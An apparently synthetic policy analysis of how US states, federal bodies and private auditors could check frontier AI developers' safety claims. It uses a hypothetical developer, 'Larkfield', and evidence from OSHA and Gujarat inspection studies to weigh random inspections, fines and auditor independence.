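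The fines are too small to deter Larkfield. In the earlier example, skipping the biology tests earns it an extra $300 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, which Larkfield takes in about every 13 minutes. Even if Larkfield were certain to be caught, Illinois would have to prove about a hundred separate violations before the fines matched the gain. Illinois also forbids Larkfield to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the engrossed text sets the penalty at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

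Refusing to hire an auditor would save Larkfield very little, though. Brundage and colleagues guess that a deep audit costs $1 million or more, and a developer without one faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The fines are probably large enough to make Larkfield hire an auditor, but not to make it give up a profitable violation that the auditor might find. For that, the law depends on how customers, staff and courts react to the published report. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. If lawyers keep the most damaging documents privileged, the auditor may have less to examine.

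OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously. Their support could mean that they want outside checks, that this one will require little of them, or both.

### California prepares for audits it does not require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but the state's SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

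SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must show to become an "independent verification organization". The agency has to consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, and its independence from the companies it assesses. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free not to use such an organization. If somebody sues Larkfield over harm from its model, a prior audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive.

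According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given Larkfield a strong reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law offers developers much less, which weakens both incentives, so demand may be low unless customers or insurers ask for the designation.

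AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives its final text. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with state AI law must register. A registered auditor must list any material gaps in the access it received, and may not check its own work or accept a job with the company during the audit. The auditor gives its report to the company and does not have to send it to the state. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint. The most it can do is remove the auditor from the register, which could end a small firm's business but matters less to a large accounting firm. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules.

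### Announcing audits before there are auditors

Illinois gave developers and auditors almost 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to significantly reduce the number of eligible auditors in the short term. Financial auditors know how to run an audit but may not understand frontier models, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. A fixed date gives both groups a reason to acquire what they lack, because they know every large developer will need an auditor in 2028.

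This announcement is more credible than a regulator's promise to inspect, because Illinois can keep it without hiring any model testers. Developers pay for the audits and cover the agency's costs of running the law. A developer that expects an audit every year won't see years without one and infer that the state lacks inspectors. The uncertainty is instead about how good the audit will be, and Larkfield would be satisfied with a cheap one by people who don't understand the model.

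Because of the delay, a developer that releases a major model every 110 days, the pace cited earlier, could still release almost five between the signing and the first audit. The first reports may come much later than January 2028, because the engrossed text requires a developer to retain an auditor each year but sets no date for finishing the audit. The lack of a deadline does let auditors spread out the work. If eight developers each needed ten people in the same month, the audits would occupy 80 of the few hundred specialists in outside safety assessment.

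California's timetable fits poorly with Illinois's, because auditors can work in Illinois throughout 2028 before anyone has to join California's register. Illinois has no register and relies on a general requirement that auditors be competent, which the developer is the first to judge. The auditing firm and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, but for individual staff the law apparently requires only that the report disclose conflicts of interest. This may be a sensible compromise, given how many specialists hold shares in frontier companies.

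An audit firm will also hesitate to hire twenty engineers now if it thinks Congress may override the law before 2028. Members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if that law or document requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

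### Who checks until then

For now, California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, and the state's Attorney General can sue them. From January 2027, the office must also publish yearly figures on safety incidents without naming the companies, according to ZwillGen. These figures will show whether developers are reporting any incidents, but not whether they are leaving some out.

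Employees are the most likely source for that, because they can know which tests the company skipped and who decided to skip them, which an outsider is unlikely to learn from the published framework. All three states give some protection to employees who report dangers or violations. California goes furthest, because employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company and recover legal fees, according to an earlier Latham & Watkins alert.

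Journalists have also obtained evidence that no inspector is known to have seen. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary, executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. OpenAI also faces a class action in a San Francisco court over the break-in. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, as an inspector might. But lawsuits usually come after the harm and can take years, and a company can settle before it has to hand over much.

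On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before release. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026). A voluntary review can help a developer that wants to find problems in its model, but it does little about a developer like Larkfield in the earlier example, which would decline the review because it gains by skipping the tests.

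### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, are not among the six companies.

The accord describes four layers of control. If Larkfield joined, it would monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, including hacking into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team would check that this monitoring worked and that engineers fixed the problems it found. An independent external auditor or evaluator would examine the same controls. A committee of independent directors would receive everyone's reports and make sure management acted on them.

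The third layer could go deeper than the Illinois audit, because the evaluator has to judge whether the controls work, not only whether the company complied with a statute. But the accord leaves out nearly everything that would make this judgment reliable. The National Law Review points out that it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method. It names no auditor and no federal agency to supervise the companies. Companies don't have to publish the results, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring it.

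Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. In the accord's cautious wording, companies "should" set up the four layers, and it may "make sense to codify" them later, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. This could be the most useful part if they settle what an auditor should test, but they would then be writing the standard for their own audits.

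The accord matters politically because audit firms considering this market now have less reason to fear the White House than they did in the summer. Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best able to assess frontier models, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but he attended the lunch where the president endorsed them.

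### The federal bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. Eastland reports that it has already met with some of the firms that may carry out the outside reviews. The center could help them agree on methods, and its technical staff would be the obvious choice to test a model directly. But the accord gives the center no authority to test models, and the June order lets developers decide whether to participate. Larkfield would face no penalty under either document if it refused the center access.

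The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and has no power to approve a model before release. On 30 September an official confirmed that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. This makes it the federal body closest to an inspector, though it has more lawyers and economists than people who can test a model for biological risks. It may also lack the president's support in this role. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the commission.

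### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had each made a more specific promise before the accord. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. At the end of the month, Eastland mentioned both commitments but named no evaluator already at work.

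An embedded evaluator could see things that a yearly auditor would miss. Suppose an evaluator working inside Larkfield learns in her third week that the biology tests are behind schedule and that managers want to release the model anyway. She can raise the problem while there is still time to run the tests, whereas the Illinois auditor might discover it ten months later.

Her contract determines what she can do next. If she may publish her findings without Larkfield's consent, the company has to consider that customers and regulators could learn of the problem before the release. If she may report only to a board committee, the outcome depends on the directors. If Larkfield can end the arrangement at a month's notice, she may hesitate to use any right she has, because her employer could lose its access and perhaps its largest client. To make its pledge credible, a company could fix a two-year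 term, pay in advance, and let the evaluator announce publicly that she had been asked to leave.

Access matters just as much. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, described earlier, relied mainly on the company's own answers. An evaluator working in the company's offices would not be much better placed unless she could choose which files and training runs to look at.

### Can anyone hold a company to its pledge?

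State law can make some pledges binding. If Larkfield commits in its framework to having an outside evaluator examine every model before release, it has to do so. In Illinois, a large developer faces a fine if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The same could happen to pledges outside a framework. If Larkfield tells customers that independent evaluators check its models when nobody does, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that sells shares to the public must also be careful about what it tells investors. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing already warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. This legal route works best for exact promises, and the accord contains few of them. A court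 can establish whether an evaluator was on site by March, but it would have trouble deciding whether internal controls were "robust".

A company can usually withdraw a promise before breaking it, which weakens the legal case. Illinois law lets Larkfield change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a rival skipped outside evaluation and released its models two months earlier, Larkfield could legally delete its own commitment to outside evaluation and explain that the market had changed.

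Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic changed the policy openly, so this was not deception. But it dropped the pledge for cases where rivals are close behind, which is when a promise to stop dangerous development is most valuable.

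This is strong evidence about pledges that could lose a developer its place in the market, such as a pledge to pause, and weaker evidence about pledges that demand less. Brundage and colleagues guess that continuous access for an outside evaluator costs several million dollars a year, which Anthropic could afford even while falling behind its competitors. A pledge to provide that access would threaten the company's market position only if an evaluator objected to a release, so the first such objection will be the real test of the pledge.

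Competition is also less of a threat if every company makes the same promise, so the accord might help even without legal force. But each company would have to know that the others were keeping the promise. The accord makes nobody responsible for checking, and companies needn't publish their audits, so a rival could stop commissioning them without Larkfield knowing.

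## Where should a small inspectorate look first?

An inspectorate that can visit only a few developers a year can choose them at random, start with those it ranks as riskiest, or follow up signals such as incident reports and tips from employees. It could base the ranking on how capable a developer's models are or what earlier inspections found. Random selection keeps every developer uncertain about whether it will be inspected, but sends inspectors to some companies that have done nothing wrong. Rankings and signals make inspectors more likely to find a problem, but a company that expects neither a high rank nor a signal has little reason to fear an inspection.

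### Three inspections for ten developers

Suppose Larkfield is one of ten developers, each developer releases one model a year, and the inspectorate has staff for three inspections. If the inspectorate chooses all three by lottery, each developer has a 30 per cent chance of inspection. If it spends all three on developers flagged by a ranking or a signal, the other seven have no chance. As a compromise, it could inspect two flagged developers and choose the third by lottery from the other eight, giving each of them a 12.5 per cent chance.

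As before, an inspection finds half of the violations, and a developer that is caught loses $3.2 billion through a fine and a market restriction. The table shows the largest gain that each rule would deter an unflagged developer from pursuing.

| How the inspectorate uses its three inspections | Chance for each unflagged developer | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| All three by lottery | 30% | $480 million |
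| One for a flagged developer, two by lottery | 22.2% | $356 million |
| Two for flagged developers, one by lottery | 12.5% | $200 million |
| All three for flagged developers | 0% | None |

Larkfield gains $300 million by skipping its biology tests. It would skip them if the inspectorate drew only one of its three targets at random, so on these figures the inspectorate should draw at least two that way.

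That conclusion changes if the violation itself can produce a signal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an employee reports the skipped tests, and that a report puts Larkfield in one of the two places for flagged developers. Its chance of inspection rises from 12.5 to about 21 per cent, its expected loss becomes $340 million, and it runs the tests. Inspectors also learn from the tip which tests to ask for. If they find the violation 90 per cent of the time when they have a tip, the expected loss is $468 million. With the same chance of a tip but no lottery, it would be only $288 million, slightly too little to deter Larkfield.

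Inspecting flagged developers deters the others only if breaking the rules makes a developer more likely to be flagged. Ranking developers by size doesn't meet this condition, because inspectors visit the largest developer whether or not it cheats. They may still have good reason to visit it, since a violation involving the most capable model could do the most harm.

### Checking one claim at every developer

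The inspectorate can check individual claims instead of examining a whole company each time. Suppose each developer's safety report makes four main claims, about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of the weights. If each claim takes a dozen auditors to check, the staff needed for three full inspections could instead check 12 claims. The inspectorate could check one randomly chosen claim at each of ten developers and have two checks left to follow up on warning signs.

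Each claim would then have a 25 per cent chance of being checked, enough to deter Larkfield from skipping the biology tests. Inspectors would also visit every developer each year, so none would go long enough without a visit to conclude that the inspectorate had no staff. Cheating on several claims would be riskier than in a lottery for full inspections. If all four of Larkfield's claims were false, inspectors would be certain to check a false one and would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, compared with about a 28 per cent chance of exposing at least one under the lottery.

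Inspectors could instead draw one training run from the year's list and compare what Larkfield declared about it with the logs. This could reveal a research model that no safety report mentions, provided the list is complete.

Smaller checks have drawbacks. Each visit needs security clearances, secure machines and time to learn the company's systems. If this preparation occupied four people per visit, ten single-claim visits would take slightly more staff than three full inspections and leave nobody to follow up signals. A company can also be truthful about biology and careless about everything else, so an occasional full inspection is still worthwhile. Developers write their own safety reports, so a company could avoid checks by claiming very little. To prevent this, the inspectorate should draw what it checks from a list of legal duties.

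### What random inspections did for workplace safety

Nobody has tested these rules on AI developers, but American workplace-safety agencies have chosen some inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that the state could have inspected but didn't. Relative to the comparison group, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and their injury costs by 26 per cent. The margins of error are wide, at 2 to 18 per cent for injury rates and 8 to 51 per cent for costs. The researchers found no sign that the inspections hurt employment, sales or the firms' survival.

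The researchers didn't have the full list from which the state drew the inspected firms, so they had to match those firms with others by industry and region. The U.S. Department of Labor's review therefore rates the causal evidence as only moderate.

The result suggests that random inspections of companies nobody suspects aren't wasted. But a factory owner can quickly put a guard on a machine, whereas Larkfield might dispute the standard for its biology tests, and better tests could take months. The study also needed 818 firms to detect an effect of this size. With ten developers, nobody could distinguish a 9 per cent improvement from chance, so an AI inspectorate will probably never prove its value to a finance ministry this way.

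Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a national programme that combined a risk ranking with a lottery. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. According to the paper's appendix, if a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could manage and software randomly selected that many.

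Each inspection prevented an estimated 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection was worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a weaker result from the researchers' preregistered analysis: injuries at inspected workplaces fell by 4 per cent over four years, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Part of the difference probably arises because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery, and the preregistered analysis did not correct for this.

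The 35-to-1 ratio of benefit to cost does not carry over to AI. An OSHA inspection cost about $3,400, whereas Brundage and colleagues guess that even a basic audit of a frontier developer costs at least $300,000. The benefit could also be far larger, but nobody can count prevented catastrophes the way OSHA counts injuries.

### What better targeting could add

OSHA had ranked workplaces for inspection by their injury rates from two years earlier. Using machine learning, Johnson and colleagues estimated that the same number of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if OSHA had inspected the workplaces where a visit would reduce injuries the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Even ranking workplaces by a simple average of their previous four years' injury rates would have worked much better than OSHA's rule,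 according to Conversable Economist.

An AI inspectorate can't train such a model on ten developers and a handful of incidents. It can still judge a developer on several years of conduct instead of one bad release, and consider where a visit would change the most. Suppose Larkfield has the most dangerous model but also a security team that fixes most faults without prompting, while a smaller rival has a slightly weaker model and no such team. Inspecting the rival might then do more good.

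*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) concedes that selection by an opaque algorithm raises concerns about transparency and fairness. With so few developers, an unexplained risk score could look like political targeting. A lottery is easier to defend, because anyone can check how the inspectorate drew the names.

They also found no sign that a higher chance of inspection reduces injuries by itself. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that OSHA did not select for inspection, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the next year. This is probably because OSHA did not disclose who was on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. The tax authorities described earlier, by contrast, had sent taxpayers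 letters about the threat. An inspectorate that wants its selection rule to deter violations should therefore publish the rule, or at least the minimum chance of inspection that every developer faces.

### One press release and many inspections

In 2009 OSHA standardised a policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), and they also had fewer injuries. The publicity probably explains the difference, because the workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise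 alike.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The number depends heavily on the method, since a draft of the same paper, Johnson (2017), gave what it called a conservative estimate of 40 or more.

Publicity about one frontier developer could influence only nine others, not 210. According to the American Economic Association's summary, publicity improved nearby workplaces about 50 per cent more than inspecting each of them would have. If that ratio held for AI, publicity about one developer would do as much as about 14 inspections of the others, which would take an inspectorate that does three a year more than four years. This is an upper guess, because Larkfield follows its regulator closely and may already have heard about the case.

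Employers reacted only where unions were strong, apparently because they feared what workers might do with the news. Frontier AI is not known for strong unions, but its engineers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, which may give them similar leverage. No one has tested whether they would use it if their company skipped a biology test. The inspectorate also has to find a violation before it can publicise one. If the violation is a weakness in how Larkfield protects its weights, the inspectorate should announce it only after the company has fixed it.

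### More inspections in Gujarat, hardly more compliance

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which could close plants or cut off their utilities but had too few inspectors. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment's design, of the same title, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants were randomly assigned extra inspections. Each of the 481 had one guaranteed inspection a year and a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average. The regulator couldn't choose which of them got the extra visits.

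The plants in this group received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479, but their compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants' pollution.

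This is the best evidence here against a pure lottery. It may be consistent with the American results, because OSHA ran its lottery among workplaces with high injury rates and the California study covered high-injury industries. Random selection may work better within a group that already has serious problems to fix. All ten frontier developers could plausibly belong to such a group, since each trains models that might be dangerous.

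Officials in Gujarat also had years of experience with their plants, and a plant that was dirty last year is likely to be dirty this year. A new AI inspectorate has no such experience, so its choices may be little better than random ones. Its first few rounds should probably rely more on the lottery, which would give it an unbiased picture of the industry and a basis for ranking developers later. More discretion also makes favouritism easier, and with ten large companies, one favoured developer could be a tenth of the industry.

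### Signals that can direct inspectors

Inspectors can learn from a developer's own incident reports which model, date and safeguard to examine. But an honest developer may report more incidents than a careless one that doesn't look for them. If every report led to a full inspection, Larkfield's lawyers would start interpreting "incident" very narrowly. It would be better for inspectors to check the failed safeguard after a prompt report, and to reserve full inspections for incidents that the company concealed.

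Employees can report violations that the company would not disclose. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. If a message says only that "the tests were a sham", inspectors can ask for the name of a test and the week when it should have taken place, which could be enough for a precise request. Even if the report is anonymous, the company may guess who wrote it if, for example, only four people at Larkfield knew about the decision to skip the tests.

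The office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, so a member of the public who thinks Larkfield hasn't assessed its model's risks can't use it to complain.

Companies that build products on a model have their own complaint channel under Article 89(2) of the AI Act. They must give their name, explain their case and attach evidence where they can. Such a company might notice that a filter stopped working after an update, or that the documentation describes a different model from the one it received. It can't see Larkfield's training runs or internal research models. It may also hesitate to sign a complaint against a supplier that could raise its prices, so an inspectorate can infer little about Larkfield's conduct from an absence of complaints.

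Expert alerts can cover risks that have not yet produced an incident. The EU's scientific panel needs a majority to send an alert, which makes frivolous alerts unlikely, but agreement may come too late when a release is two weeks away. Outside experts work largely from public evidence, so they are more likely to notice that a type of model is becoming harder to monitor than to notice that Larkfield skipped a test.

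Computing thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ operations in American state laws, show which developers belong in the lottery. They can't rank the ten by conduct, because a careful company and a reckless one can use the same amount of computing power. They also miss models that are dangerous because of better methods or data rather than size. A sudden change in a developer's computing use is more informative. If Larkfield's next training run uses ten times as much computing power as its last, inspectors have a reason to check whether its tests and security have kept up.

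### False alarms and silence

Suppose one of the ten developers breaks the rules each year. The inspectorate receives a signal about roughly 30 per cent of violators and, mistakenly, about 10 per cent of compliant developers. Over ten years, that means signals in 3 of the 10 cases of violation and 9 of the 90 cases of compliance. A flagged developer then has a 25 per cent chance of being a violator, compared with about 8 per cent for an unflagged one. It makes sense to inspect flagged developers first, even though three out of four flags are false. But an inspectorate that inspected only those developers would miss seven of the ten violations.

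A false alarm wastes less staff time if the first response is small. Two officials could ask for the test report and the matching computing logs before anyone sends a dozen specialists. The inspectorate should set aside its lottery places at the start of the year. Otherwise many complaints, perhaps from competitors, could use up all its capacity and leave the unflagged developers with no chance of inspection.

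Workplace injury data have the same weakness. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* says that targeting by injury rates alone sends OSHA to many firms that follow the rules, and misses firms that under-report injuries or expose workers to hazards that haven't yet caused serious harm. Missing this last group is especially worrying for AI, because a developer could have no incidents on record until the first catastrophe.

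Each year, OSHA added to its target list some workplaces that had not answered its survey or had reported very low injury rates, to check whether their data were reliable. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a developer that reports no incidents while its competitors report several. But if developers average two reportable incidents a year and these occur independently, even an honest developer will have none in about one year in seven. Among ten honest developers, one or two would have nothing to report in a typical year, so one year without reports justifies checking a few logs but hardly a full inspection.

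Developers may also try to avoid the signals that trigger inspections. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces had kept their reported injuries just below OSHA's cutoffs. But those cutoffs were hard to predict, and OSHA audited a random sample of the reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. If an AI inspectorate announced that three incidents would trigger an inspection, some companies would probably stop reporting at two. The inspectorate could instead publish the minimum chance of inspection and the kinds of signal it considers, but keep the exact scores confidential.

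### Why punish false answers?

Every way of choosing targets except a lottery depends on information, and much of it comes from the developers. A false answer from a developer can send inspectors to the wrong company or lead them to skip an inspection they should have made. Punishing false answers takes relatively little audit capacity because officials only have to compare an answer with the company's own records, which doesn't require a team of biologists or an agreed standard for how safe a model should be.

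Inaccurate answers from a company can create extra work for a regulator. On 9 November 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined Meta £450,000 for inaccurate answers to five questions in two formal requests, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026). The questions concerned WhatsApp's business messaging, not AI. Ofcom had to spend extra staff time finding errors, asking for clarification and verifying data. It also withdrew and replaced a correction it had already published after Meta reported errors in its figures, according to *Business messaging*, an Ofcom statement on the same market.

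The fine would have been £600,000 without a 25 per cent discount, which Meta received for admitting liability and settling. Such a discount gives a company some reason to admit its mistakes. But the process was slow, with more than two years between the first request and the fine.

The amount, £450,000 or roughly $600,000, is also far too small to deter a large company with something serious to hide. Larkfield earns that much in about eight minutes. Ofcom had earlier fined the provider of OnlyFans, a subscription video platform, £1.05 million over its responses to information requests. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that under Britain's Online Safety Act, companies and their senior managers can also be criminally liable for failing to provide information. Executives may fear criminal liability more than a fine the company can easily pay.

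The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover for a false answer, which makes lying much more expensive. Suppose the regulator asks every developer for proof of its biology tests and checks one answer in ten against the company's records. Each check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a false answer, because a missing test is easy to spot. If Larkfield skips the tests and lies, it has an 8 per cent chance of losing $3.2 billion. Its expected loss is $256 million, which is less than the $300 million it gains. A separate $1.2 billion fine for the lie would raise the expected loss to $352 million and make skipping the tests unprofitable. This assumes that the courts would let the regulator impose both fines in full.

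Such a penalty works while Larkfield's managers are deciding whether to skip the tests and know that somebody will have to sign the answer. It won't make Larkfield confess once it has skipped them, because the truth would then cost it $3.2 billion for certain. The penalty also works only if the questions are precise. Almost any answer is defensible if officials ask whether Larkfield's testing was adequate, so they should ask when the outside testers finished and who received their report. Larkfield then has to give a date and names that officials can check.

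## Can private auditors paid by developers stand in for public inspectors?

Private auditors could check many more models than any government office can now, and the developers would pay for it. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Larkfield's auditor knows that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The harm from a lenient report is uncertain and distant, and might never be traced to the audit.

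Lawfare's *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* argues that many "third-party" audits shouldn't be called that, because a contractor whom the company picks and pays has much the same incentives as an employee. It cites a 2002 article in which Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore concluded that ambiguity increases auditors' bias. Whether a model's safeguards are adequate is largely a matter of judgement, so an auditor can favour the client without lying outright.

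Two cybersecurity cases support this. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission required Twitter to have an independent professional assess its security every two years. The assessors found its security sufficient even during a major breach. In the same year a unit of Ernst & Young began annual audits of Equifax, the credit bureau with the unpatched vulnerabilities, and certified that the bureau met information security standards.

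Private audits could make up for some leniency by covering more releases. Suppose the law requires an audit of every Larkfield release, and the auditor finds half of the violations. With $3.2 billion at stake, Larkfield would run its biology tests even if the auditor reported only about one in five of its findings to the regulator. But an auditor who wants to keep a client won't choose at random which findings to hide. It would probably report some missing signatures and leave out the skipped biology tests.

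### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where more inspections by the pollution regulator had hardly improved compliance. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants there. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Plants in the treatment group had randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool. Checkers also went back to some plants at random to test whether the auditors had reported accurately.

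Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The new rules made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group then cut their emissions.

The study reports that auditors under the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead says that false passes were 80 per cent more likely when the factory chose and paid the auditor, which would be a much smaller difference. If auditors gave 10 false passes under the reformed system, the study's figure implies 50 under the old one, while the summary's implies 18.

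The fall in emissions is the most important result for deterrence. The experiment changed the auditors' incentives and left the pollution limits unchanged, yet the plants polluted less, presumably because their managers expected an accurate report to cause them trouble. However, the experiment changed three things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payments could not count on the same result.

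Central payment would be one of the easier parts for an AI regime to copy, because it works with any number of auditors. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year into a pool, Larkfield's payment would be 0.0025 per cent of its revenue. The regulator would pay the auditors from the pool, so Larkfield could not end an auditor's contract over an unfavourable report.

Random assignment needs several qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. If only four firms can audit Larkfield and two of them have recently advised it, the regulator can choose only between the other two. If only one team in the country can properly test the biology claims, the regulator can't assign that test at random, but it could still randomly assign the rest of the audit, such as the check on who approved the release.

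Repeat checks need a second team, but only for a sample of the work. They are also harder than in Gujarat, where a checker could measure the same plant's emissions again. Larkfield may have updated its model by the time the checkers arrive, and two competent testers may disagree about which answers are dangerous. So the auditor should record its test questions and scoring, and Larkfield should keep a copy of the exact version tested.

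Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy and businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single method because there is so little evidence. An insurer wants to know the true risk, at least up to the policy limit, but has much less reason to pay for an investigation of a catastrophe that would cost far more than that limit.

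Even if auditors are paid by a neutral source, they may hold shares in Larkfield or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and would require waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent Larkfield employee could do a narrow technical task for the audit without leading it.

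### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their proposal covers misuse, unintended model behaviour and information security. It also covers harms that the laws in California and New York leave out, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm.

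They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | Now |
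| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view inside the model, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full view inside all models, any record or employee, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
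| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, visits at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depend on large investments soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, and want those with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

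Suppose Larkfield skips its biology tests but writes in its safety report that it ran them. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept that statement, though its own tests might reveal the model's dangerous abilities. An AAL-2 auditor would try to reproduce a sample of Larkfield's results and could notice that they didn't exist. If Larkfield had forged convincing results, exposing the forgery might take an AAL-3 audit.

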